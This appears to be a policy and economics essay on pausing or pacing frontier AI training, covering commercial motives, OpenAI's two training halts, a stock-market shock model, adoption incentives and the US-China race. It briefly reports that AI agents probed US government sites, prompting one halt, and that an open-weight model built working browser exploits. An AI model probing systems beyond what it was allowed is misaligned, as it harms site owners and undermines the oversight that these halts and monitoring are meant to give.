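Some observers suspect that the companies' interest in pacing is partly commercial. Ben Thompson thinks the safety concern is sincere but argues that slower progress would also solve several business problems. He says models improve so fast that several overhangs build up, including the capability overhang, which slower progress would give the companies time to reduce. They could improve their harnesses and teach customers what the models can do without starting again for each new release.

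Albergotti (2026) similarly suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the largest and most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. The accounts give this some support, since Anthropic spends far more on computing for research and other internal uses than on computing for paying customers.

A joint pause would also make the market more stable, because customers would have less reason to switch between AI companies without new releases. Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sacra describes them moving work back and forth as new releases change which model is best for a task. This switching affected Anthropic in the third quarter, when its growth slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to complaints about Anthropic's models and partly to the strength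 of OpenAI's Astra.

But price competition would probably get worse. The companies would all have spare chips at the same time, and their models would do much the same things. Once a company has paid for a chip, running it costs little more than the electricity, so it's better to sell the capacity at almost any price than to leave it idle. Today a company can charge more for the best model. Anthropic, for example, charges five times as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for Sonnet 5.5, its cheaper model for everyday work. It would be hard to keep charging that much more if two rivals sold models of about the same ability and nobody could release a better one. Outside developers who ignored the pause, especially those with open-weight models, would add to the pressure on prices.

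Prices are already falling. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and price cuts tied to new model versions took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI has been cutting its own prices aggressively. So far, growth in usage has more than made up for the cuts. The airline problem becomes serious only when capacity exceeds demand, and for now chips are in short supply.

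Thompson's own theory of profit weakens the case for a slowdown. He argues that profits move away from the interchangeable parts of an industry and towards the parts that companies have tightly integrated. Paused models would become more interchangeable, particularly as customers like Microsoft build harnesses that can switch between them. The AI companies would then have to make money from something else, such as their own harnesses or finished products for lawyers and accountants.

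AI companies could sell their own applications, but this would bring them into competition with their customers. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product. During a pause, a customer could switch like this and lose very little, because the alternative model would be about as good.

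The companies' plans don't suggest that they would welcome a long pause. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. It also won't limit its pace on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators. A joint pause would address the fear of losing to rivals, but it would also put the plan on hold. A company might well prefer a slower race, in which it could still get ahead, to a complete stop in which everyone sells the same thing.

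### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI has stopped some of its training twice, both times after security incidents. The first time, after an incident in July 2026, it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* that by 18 August the company had resumed some of that work and was continuing smaller runs and evaluations, but its largest planned frontier run was still on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

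OpenAI's second halt began on 25 September and covered training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company set no date for resuming and said it expected to have to pause again as problems emerged.

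Neither halt appears to have driven customers away. Sacra notes that in the week ending 18 August, the day OpenAI announced the first halt, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna was the third most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Claude Opus 5 was ninth. The ranking is based on tokens rather than spending, and Luna's low price probably helped. OpenAI's products had more than a billion weekly users that month. In the quarter that contained both halts, Anthropic lost momentum, partly because customers liked OpenAI's new model so much.

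The halts are a weak test of whether a company could sell the same models for years, because customers never had to go without a new one. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the halt would affect later releases. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September and its successor by November. The halts do show that a company can stop a large training run for several weeks and go on serving customers as usual.

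OpenAI also gave an idea of what safer training costs, estimating that its new monitoring would use computing equal to about 20 per cent of the inference it monitors. That is a noticeable expense for a company already losing $12 billion a quarter, and some of its shareholders were unhappy that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. 刘 also describes online sceptics who wondered whether laboratories might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference, which is another argument for the kind of audited records that Larsen and Dean propose.

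## What investors and adopters expect of future models

OpenAI's halts lasted weeks, so investors could assume that better models would still arrive roughly on schedule. An official pause of a year or more would change that expectation, and share prices would react on the day governments announced it, before any customer had gone without anything.

A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so its price depends heavily on how fast people expect those profits to grow. In the simplest textbook formula,

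P = D/(r − g)

where D is next year's payout to shareholders, r is the annual return they require and g is the growth they expect. If D is $1, r is 10 per cent and g is 6 per cent, the share is worth $25. If bad news lowers g to 4 per cent, the share is worth $16.67, a third less, although next year's payout hasn't changed. A pause could do this to AI companies while every existing model went on running.

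### Shares and loans that count on better models

Roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on what Axios calls the AI narrative. Axios's claim that a record third of American wealth depends on the same shares looks too high, because 40 per cent of a market worth about $70 trillion is $28 trillion, less than a fifth of what American households own. Even so, a large fall in those shares would reduce the value of many pensions.

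Chipmakers are the most exposed, because they sell mainly to companies building new data centres. By the end of August 2026, shares in the memory maker Micron had risen 220 per cent that year and those in Marvell 185 per cent, according to International Business Times' *NVIDIA's Record Quarter Confirms Chipmakers Are Winning the AI Boom* (2026). A fund holding the seven largest technology companies had gained 4 per cent. 郑 (2026) reports in *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, gained $441.5 billion in market value on 27 August after it forecast revenue growth of about 70 per cent for its 2028 financial year. Its current sales do not explain a gain of that size.

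Lenders have made a similar bet with less room for error. Suppose a developer borrows $8 billion to build a $10 billion data centre, and a pause cuts the rent it can charge by 30 per cent. If the building's value falls in proportion, to $7 billion, the owner's stake is gone and the loan exceeds the building's value by $1 billion. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post that favours pacing, says the two leading AI companies keep racing partly because they need to pay off debt and justify their valuations.

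### McCluskey's two-year pause

Peter McCluskey built the most detailed public model of this shock in May 2026, partly because he was worried about his own investments; about a third of his wealth was in Micron. In his scenario, job losses and some alarming accidents persuade governments in late 2027 that AI is somewhat more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency then enforces drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028.

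In McCluskey's scenario, the limits apply to data centres above a threshold that roughly matches the best AI of 2026. He doesn't expect perfect enforcement, so he assumes progress slows by a factor of five instead of stopping. Spending on training falls by 90 per cent, and the spare chips make inference cheaper, which brings in some extra customers. Robotics continues almost as before. In 2030 training resumes under regulation, and AI then improves half as fast as it would have without regulation.

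He projects the following revenue for the fast-growing part of the AI industry, in trillions of dollars:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.93 | 1.52 | 2.43 | 3.84 | 32.42 | 200.55 |
| Pause in 2028 and 2029 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.22 | 1.67 | 7.39 | 25.97 |

Revenue on the paused path is close to what supporters of the harvest argument would expect. It dips by 2 per cent in the first year, grows by a third in the second, and by 2030 is 80 per cent higher than before the pause. Investors still lose heavily, because the prices they paid assumed the revenue in the top row.

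His median estimate is that the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, would immediately fall by 27.8 per cent. The table shows his estimated losses for each sector. "Hyperscalers" are the companies with the largest cloud data centres: Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle.

| | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
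| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Other companies | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Whole index | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

McCluskey expects markets to overreact to a pause at first, partly because investors who bought shares with borrowed money would have to sell. He expects companies outside AI to recover nearly all their losses within a year. He also expects interest rates of about 7 per cent in 2029 with a pause and 11 per cent without one, since a slower boom needs less capital. Lower rates make a company's future profits worth more today.

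One reader of the model objected that it seems to confuse the market with the economy, because money that leaves AI shares moves into the next most promising investment. This is a good reason not to treat the $20 trillion fall as $20 trillion of lost goods and services. Much of the fall is the value of future output that a pause would prevent or delay, so adding it to an estimate of lost GDP counts the same loss twice. Another reader thought that only the mass replacement of human labour could justify the valuations. If so, part of the shareholders' loss in a pause would be wages that workers keep.

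But some of the damage would be real and immediate. Banks with bad data-centre loans lend less to everyone, and people whose pensions have shrunk spend less. McCluskey thinks the shock would create moderate political pressure to weaken the pause, while voters worried about their jobs would push the other way. Some investors also fear the money would never come back.

### How far existing models soften the fall

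McCluskey varied training dependence, among other inputs, using 0.5 as the middle value. At 0.25, where most of the value comes from deploying and refining existing models, a pause still lowers the index by 22.2 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent at 0.8. A pause would therefore lower the index by more than a fifth even if the harvest argument is mostly right about existing models.

| What McCluskey varied | Milder assumption | Harsher assumption |
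|---|---|---|
| Training dependence (0.25 or 0.8) | −22.2% | −31.2% |
| How central AI is to economic growth (0.4 or 0.95) | −22.5% | −31.8% |
| Yearly growth in available computing power (40% or 80%) | −24.1% | −30.8% |
| Speed of progress after the pause (75% or 30% of unregulated) | −24.5% | −30.3% |
| Length of the pause (one year or four) | −27.5% | −29.6% |

Even with training dependence and AI's importance to growth both at their lowest, the fall is 18.9 per cent.

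The strangest result is in the last row, where a four-year pause costs investors hardly more than a one-year pause. This suggests that the pause itself doesn't cause most of their losses. In the revenue projections, the two paths differ by about $543 trillion in total up to 2040, but only $1.8 trillion of that arises in 2028 and 2029. Nearly all the rest comes later, when AI is improving at half speed under regulation.

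McCluskey didn't publish a case in which training returns to full speed, but its effect can be roughly calculated. If a pause delayed all of AI's profits by two years, their present value at an interest rate of 11 per cent would fall by 1 − 1/1.11², or about 19 per cent. AI companies make up just over half of his index, so the index would fall by about 10 per cent, before any panic. The loss would be smaller if existing models kept earning in the meantime. On this reckoning, most of the 27.8 per cent reflects a belief that governments, having paused AI once, would keep it slow afterwards. If investors believed it, a firm commitment about what happens at the end of a pause might protect them more than any amount of unused value in existing models.

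### Weak points in the model

McCluskey assumes that without a pause, economic growth would rise to 30 per cent a year by 2040. He says this figure is mainly a guess at what investors will believe in 2028, and he expects AI's power to surprise them in 2027. If growth climbed steadily to that rate from about 3 per cent today, the economy in 2040 would be roughly nine times its present size. Moll and Imas's baseline for the next 10 to 15 years was annual growth of 4 to 5 per cent, and Jones expected an even slower start.

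In September 2026, investors did not expect AI to raise economic growth to 30 per cent. The American government could then borrow for 30 years at 5.38 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Few people would lend at that rate if they expected 30 per cent growth halfway through the loan, because they could earn far more elsewhere. If a pause were announced while investors expected less growth, asset prices would probably fall much less, because they would include less growth to lose.

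Some investors expected the building boom to slow even without a pause, and *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026) described some of them preparing for this in July. UBS forecast that growth in the hyperscalers' capital spending would slow to 25 per cent in 2027 and 6 per cent in 2028, according to Read's summary in the same article. If UBS is right, chipmakers' shares could lose some of their value before a pause in 2028 began, so investors would have less to lose from the pause itself.

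The model's output also includes an impossible "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.51 trillion, more than eleven times the $72 trillion at which it values the whole index. This is 7.5 times the present value of the lost revenue, $111.93 trillion, so the program seems to have multiplied that revenue by a price-to-sales ratio. Such a ratio converts one year's sales into a company's value, so applying it to more than a decade of sales counts future revenue many times. The sector losses add up to $20 trillion, so the mistake doesn't seem to have affected the 27.8 per cent figure. Still, it is a reason to trust the model more for the direction and rough ranking of the losses than for their size.

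### The market on 14 September 2026

Investors got a small taste of the real thing on the Monday after Amodei published his September essay. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had supported him over the weekend. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, recorded how American shares moved that morning:

| | 14 September, morning | McCluskey's immediate change |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers (Philadelphia Semiconductor Index) | almost −6% | −56.2% |
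| Alphabet | almost +2% | −34.1% (all hyperscalers) |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | |
| Meta | about +1.4% | |
| Amazon | about −1.6% | |

The S&P 500 closed down only 0.48 per cent, and Xinhua reports that communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.79 per cent. Nvidia lost 3.36 per cent, or $176.6 billion, of its market value. In Tokyo, SoftBank fell 10 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and its shares were among the closest public proxies for the value of a frontier AI company because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet listed.

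McCluskey was right that chipmakers would suffer more than hyperscalers, but he expected the hyperscalers to lose a third of their value, and three of the four rose. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg an explanation close to the harvest argument. He said that if progress slows, the hyperscalers can stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Their revenue would keep rising while their spending fell. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which left it with much more cash.

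Investors' reaction to the autumn's results supports Luria. *AI绑架美股七姐妹* (虎嗅网, 2026) compares that reaction company by company. Alphabet's cloud revenue grew by 103 per cent in a year, but the company spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the quarter and paid out more cash than it took in. Its shares fell by 12.64 per cent the next day, the worst day in its history, although disappointing growth in search advertising probably contributed. Tesla's operating profit more than halved, yet its shares held steady after it cut its planned spending for the year from $25 billion to $20 billion. Shareholders who think a company is overspending might welcome a pause that forced all its rivals to cut back too.

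But the hyperscalers have more to lose than Luria suggests. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had about $1.8 trillion of cloud orders still to deliver, and AI companies placed some of the largest. Anthropic's commitments of $895.4 billion equal about half that sum, though it owes part of them to other suppliers. If a pause left AI companies unable to pay, the hyperscalers would still have the data centres but would lose these customers.

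The day's share moves were also weak evidence of how markets would react to a real pause. Luria pointed out that no company had announced a moratorium on training, and he doubted that they were slowing down. Oil prices and bond yields were also rising, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Those pressures could explain a general fall in shares, but they don't easily explain why chipmakers fell while Microsoft rose. Nvidia had already lost about 5 per cent over the four trading days before the essay came out, as AI researchers argued in public about the risks of their work, which was more than it lost on the day itself.

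### A reason to wait

Expectations can also lower the cost of a pause. A firm that expects a much better model next year has a reason to delay adopting this year's, and a pause removes that reason.

Suppose it costs a firm 100 to adopt AI in one department. The firm looks five years ahead and discounts future money by 10 per cent a year. If it adopts now, it earns 30 a year for five years. If it waits a year for a better model, it earns 45 a year for the remaining four. At that rate, an income of 1 a year is worth 3.79 today if it lasts five years and 3.17 if it lasts four.

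| | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 30 × 3.79 − 100 | 14 |
| Wait a year, and a better model arrives | (45 × 3.17 − 100) / 1.1 | 39 |
| Wait a year, and no better model arrives | (30 × 3.17 − 100) / 1.1 | −4 |

The firm should wait if it expects the better model, which returns 45 a year, and adopt now if it knows that none is coming. A smaller improvement also justifies waiting, as long as next year's model would return more than about 36 a year, roughly a fifth more than today's. A 36 per cent chance of the model that returns 45 is also enough, because the firm can drop the project if that model doesn't appear.

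Even a short pause could change the firm's decision. If the better model arrived after two years instead of one, the firm would have only three years to benefit from it, and waiting would be worth about 10, less than the 14 from adopting now. But if the firm expected a burst of progress after the pause to produce a model that returned at least 47 a year, it would wait the two years. A pause with a known end date could therefore halt adoption as well as training if firms expected a much better model afterward.

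The pause speeds up adoption here, but the firm gains less. Without a pause, the firm would have waited and gained 39. With one, it adopts at once and gains 14. Adopting early makes up for about a third of the loss. Someone looking only at usage statistics would see a department that adopted AI a year early and might conclude that the pause had helped. In terms of the earlier algebra, a rises faster on the paused path while K stays behind.

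The incentive to wait is also much weaker if the firm can swap models later. If it adopts now, earns 30 in the first year, and then pays to upgrade and earns 45 a year after that, it does better than by waiting as long as the upgrade costs less than 20, a fifth of the original outlay. For a law firm that uses a model through ordinary software, an upgrade may cost almost nothing. Firms have the most reason to wait if they would have to build elaborate checks and workarounds for today's models and then discard them.

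### Whether firms really wait

When customers put off buying a product because they expect a better one, the computer industry calls it the Osborne effect, after a company that supposedly ruined its own sales in 1983 by announcing a better machine too early. Historians doubt that the announcement caused the company's failure. Evidence on whether the effect occurs with AI is thin. No one seems to have surveyed firms on whether they are waiting for a better model, and the indirect signs suggest that most are not.

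In the Census figures, the odds that an American business used AI grew at a roughly constant rate from 2023 to 2026. If many firms had been waiting for better models, adoption would probably have slowed when progress was fastest, because the next model was then most worth waiting for. Customers also move work between OpenAI and Anthropic as new models come out, so upgrading must be cheap for many of them. Waiting may matter more for large one-off projects, such as connecting a hospital's records to a model, but these hardly show up in surveys that only record whether a business uses AI.

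Microsoft blames slow AI adoption on how firms are organised. It cites Ethan Mollick's complaint that cautious IT departments and old processes keep firms from getting the most out of AI. It also draws on Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who has spent 30 years studying why productivity tends to dip before a new technology raises it. Firms spend heavily on training and reorganisation first, and the benefits come later. Microsoft sells AI to these firms, so it has an obvious reason to blame something other than the models. But if Microsoft is right, a pause would persuade few firms to adopt AI sooner, because few were waiting for better models.

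Slower progress might still help firms that have already started adopting AI. If each new generation of models forces a firm to reorganise again, it may never get past the dip. *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* (2026) describes models and training methods advancing faster than organisations and universities can support them. Visitors to an AI engineering conference leave thinking that everyone is automating whole companies, while people elsewhere wonder what the data centres are for.

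Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that people who want faster technological progress should support pacing. The subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying about the drawbacks of haste. Rao is not a safety campaigner, and four days after the essay first appeared, he published another that mocked effective altruism, a movement closely associated with AI safety, for promising to solve the problem.

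The worked example shows one way Rao's claim could be true. If pacing cut next year's improvement from 50 per cent to 20 per cent, the firm would adopt now, just as it would in a full pause, and models would still get better. Slower progress would therefore make AI spread faster. The firm would still be worse off than if it had waited for the much better model, so the case for pacing has to rest on benefits to others. Early adopters make mistakes that later ones can avoid, and they train workers who then change jobs. To make up for the firm's loss, its early start would have to be worth about 25 to everyone else, nearly twice what the firm gains by adopting. The first hospital to get a model working safely with its records might well benefit other hospitals that much, but the five-hundredth probably wouldn't.

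## Competitors who do not pause

A hospital that uses a model to write up patients' notes will get equally good notes from it next year, whatever other AI companies release in the meantime. The company that sells the model is less secure, because customers compare its model with others on the market. If rivals keep training while the company pauses, its model will compare less well with each of their releases.

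### Absolute and relative value

A model's absolute value is what it does for its user, regardless of what anyone else has. Its relative value comes from being better than the models of competitors or enemies. The hospital's notes have absolute value, while market share and most military advantages are relative. A pause leaves the absolute value of existing models intact, but their relative value lasts only if rivals pause too.

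Most of the value of earlier technologies didn't depend on having them before rivals did. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but didn't change the balance of power, and which every developed country now has. If AI is similar, a country that pauses for two years while others carry on will miss some benefits for a while and can then buy or copy the improvements. But the post limits this argument to the case where AI matters no more than electricity, cars or computers. Most people who want a pause think AI matters far more, so they can't easily use the comparison to dismiss worries about rivals.

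Relative value also affects people who aren't trying to compete with anyone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. A hospital that takes a month to install updates was fairly safe when only a few experts could build such attacks. It becomes much less safe as such models spread, even though its own AI works as well as before. In a report on competition between the United States and China, JPMorganChase warns that Anthropic's Mythos could widen gaps in capability "overnight" and expects China to develop something comparable.

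The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* describes a lead of a few months as "effectively meaningless" for military purposes, because armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield. If this is right, a country could lose its lead in models for a year without becoming much weaker militarily, since its forces would still be learning to use older ones. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because the model does most of the work itself.

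### One company pauses

If Anthropic stopped frontier training and nobody else did, OpenAI or Google would probably have a clearly better model within months. Companies that already move work between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave easily. The heaviest spenders, such as firms that rely on coding agents, would likely go first. Customers who use Claude for ordinary office work might stay for years.

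They might not keep paying the same price, though, because open-weight models would catch up with the frozen one. Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open-weight models, have trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released its V4 model. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the gap had closed but that newer American models could reopen it.

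Estimates of the lag also depend on the method. New models come out weeks or months apart, and two rarely have exactly the same score. Comparing a Chinese model with the American model that scores just above it understates the lag, and comparing it with the one that scores just below overstates it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends fitting smooth trend lines to both sets of scores and measuring the distance between them.

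On this record, a company that stopped improving its frontier model would face an equally good open-weight model in roughly four to 14 months. Any firm with suitable chips could then serve that model, and competition among those firms would push the price towards the cost of serving it. The price could fall a long way, since serving paying customers costs Anthropic at most about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If other firms had the same costs and added a 20 per cent markup, they would charge about 18 cents for what Anthropic sold for a dollar.

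Extra sales would not make up for a fall of 82 per cent. If the company used all its research chips to serve customers and sold 3.7 times as much, as in the earlier calculation, its revenue would still drop by a third. In the third quarter of 2026, that would have turned Anthropic's operating loss of $0.6 billion into one of more than $6 billion.

This is close to the worst case. Chips are scarce, so the firms undercutting Anthropic would struggle to serve everyone at that price, and many customers will pay extra for security, support and a harness they already know. But Wu (2026) argues in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?* that China is already reducing profit margins on premium AI with models that are cheap enough and good enough for mass adoption. The pressure also comes from many labs. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts America's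 three leading frontier labs with a changing group of dozens in China, each strong enough to reshape the economics of AI.

In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Ben Thompson (2026) is less worried and expects the frontier laboratories to be fine. He could well be right about companies that keep improving their models, but a company that paused alone would soon no longer be at the frontier.

If one company paused, the public would lose very little, since customers could switch to its rivals, but it would not gain much safety either. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that if even one major developer stays out of an industry slowdown, the world still faces almost as much risk.

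### How long China would need to catch up

If the American government made all its AI companies pause together, they would not lose customers to one another, and their main competitors would be Chinese. President Trump rejects a slowdown because of this competition with China. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

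The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers train their models on the output of American models (distillation) and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American progress stopped, they would have to do more of the work themselves.

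These figures imply a rough estimate of how much China relies on American progress. If the gap stays about the same from year to year, China is advancing about as fast as the United States. If China took 12 months to make four to eight months' worth of progress, it would be advancing at between a third and two thirds of the American speed.

Other estimates of the lead are similar or slightly longer. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put it at six to nine months in November 2026. The table shows how long China would need at half its current speed, the middle of the implied range.

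| Source | American lead | Catch-up time at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| The Cipher Brief, citing DeepSeek | 3–6 months | 6–12 months |
| AI Futures Project | 4–8 months | 8–16 months |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Hoover Institution | 6–9 months | 12–18 months |

Half speed is only a guess, and people who follow Chinese AI disagree about how much it depends on American help. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and training tasks bought from American suppliers. They think distillation deserves the most attention, because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to prevent.

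*America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, slowing the development of those models might slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and points out that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at the AI company Zyphra, is more sceptical that China depends on distillation. It argues that Chinese laboratories distil mainly because this is cheaper and less trouble than paying experts to write training examples, and that China has plenty of experts who could write them. Distilled examples mostly give a model a good start, while the big gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If that is right, China would catch up in closer to seven months than 14.

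Keeping existing models in use also helps China catch up. During an American pause, the best American models would still be on sale, so Chinese developers could keep distilling from them until their own models were about as good. They would lose this help only when they tried to pull ahead. China might therefore catch up in less than a year and then advance more slowly. But if it caught up after one year and continued at half speed, a three-year American pause would leave it ahead by a year of progress at today's pace, which is a larger lead than the United States has now on any of the estimates in the table.

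### Nine times the computing power

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in October, Parrack (2026) argues that America's most important advantage is its computing power rather than a few months' lead in models. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China does, and Parrack concludes that this advantage is large enough for the country to pace frontier development.

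Part of the argument is about research speed. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing as its Chinese counterpart. This doesn't make its research 3.5 times as fast, because researchers can't run everything in parallel. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack's estimate is that the American laboratory would work about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. That is close to the square root of the difference in computing:

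√3.5 ≈ 1.87

An American laboratory could then match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 1/3.5, or about 29 per cent, of its current research computing, assuming both devote the same share of their computing to research. If it used twice as much as the Chinese laboratory, it would work about 1.4 times as fast by the square-root rule and still free up more than 40 per cent of its research computing. Larsen and Dean's example would leave capabilities research with about 30 per cent of its original computing, which by Parrack's figures would be just about enough to keep up.

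The gap is wider for smaller Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

The rest of the argument is about deployment. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, in the economy or in the armed forces. Parrack imagines them as several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, with plenty left over for other work. The advantage grows if China spends heavily on research. Suppose China has one unit of computing and the United States has nine. If China puts half a unit into research and the United States matches that, the ratio of what they have left is

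(9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 17

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact starting ratio. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing as China. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. By their figures, the United States would have about 13 times as much left for deployment. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave shares of 77 and 12 per cent and had already argued that the difference lets the United States deploy AI broadly even when the two countries' models are close in capability.

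Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow development much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give American laboratories time to improve their security. A lead in models is worth little if China can steal the model files, and the laboratories are not on track to stop a determined state from doing so. The AI Futures Project also thinks that slowing down while improving security quickly could leave the United States with a *larger* lead by the time AI exceeds human ability.

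None of this shows that a full halt would be safe for the United States. Under pacing, American laboratories would keep doing enough research to stay level or ahead. In a halt they would do none, so they would lose the benefit of faster research. All nine units of computing could go to deployment, but this would mean more AI workers of the same quality only until Chinese models pulled ahead.

After that, the United States would have more copies of its models running, but China's models would be more capable. Whether quantity would make up for quality depends on the task. Suppose an American model finds a particular software flaw in 5 per cent of attempts. In nine independent attempts, it would have a 37 per cent chance of finding the flaw at least once, compared with 30 per cent for a single attempt by a better Chinese model. But if the American model can't find the flaw at all, more attempts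 would not help.

### How the advantage could fail

Parrack considers three objections to relying on computing power: that China might pool its chips while the United States couldn't, that export controls might fail, and that the United States might accidentally lose its lead.

Pooling matters because a country trains a frontier model in one project, while its computing power may be spread across many companies. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China only needs enough computing power in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. It judged that China had enough chips to match training runs on about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000.

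Parrack replies that even if China put half its computing into research, each leading American laboratory is large enough to match that with a small fraction of its own. If four laboratories shared the nine American units equally, each would have 2.25 units and would need 0.5, or 22 per cent, to match a pooled Chinese effort. This is fairly reassuring for pacing but much less so for a halt. CSIS expects that by 2030 a single frontier model will need millions of chips if current trends continue, which would make it harder for China to keep up. An American halt would stop that growth on the American side, and China would need only enough chips to pass the existing frontier.

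The export-control objection is more serious, because the nine-to-one ratio could change quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, chips installed in the latest year make up about 60 per cent of the total. Suppose China's share of new chips rose from 10 to 30 per cent for one year and America's share fell by the same 20 points. China would then have about 22 per cent of the world's AI computing and the United States about 60 per cent, so the American advantage, now about seven to one, would fall to less than three to one.

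The United States has agreed to sell China Nvidia's H200, a chip with about 32 per cent more processing power than China's best chip, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. The Trump administration introduced rules in January to manage the volume of exports, but AI Frontiers argues that they don't protect America's relative advantage. Chinese companies have also obtained restricted chips through extensive smuggling networks, according to Axios.

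The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* includes the more hopeful claim that closing every loophole would give the United States a lead of years instead of months. That outcome looks unlikely. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and predicts something in between. An American pause could make strict enforcement even harder, because if American companies bought fewer chips, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to press for permission to sell them to China.

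The United States might lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project responds that it could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Parrack's estimate of research speed suggests this might work. If China got three months ahead and American laboratories then worked 1.9 times as fast, they would catch up in a little over three months. But that advantage assumes both countries have equally capable models. If China were ahead, its better models would speed up its own research, so the American advantage would be smaller. American officials would also have to notice China's progress in time, and they might not if a Chinese laboratory kept its best model secret.

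### All leading countries pause

If every leading country paused frontier training, no country's models would fall behind, and existing models would keep much of their relative value as well as their absolute value. The pause could also last much longer. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, but years and potentially decades through an international agreement.

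However, a hastily arranged agreement might prevent people from using existing models. The group warns that if governments had not prepared, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily to ensure that nobody was training on them. The hospital could then lose the model that writes its notes. To avoid this, the group proposes fitting data centres in advance with equipment that limits them to inference. Scott Singer, Leicht's colleague at Carnegie, also calls for investment in verification, but says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

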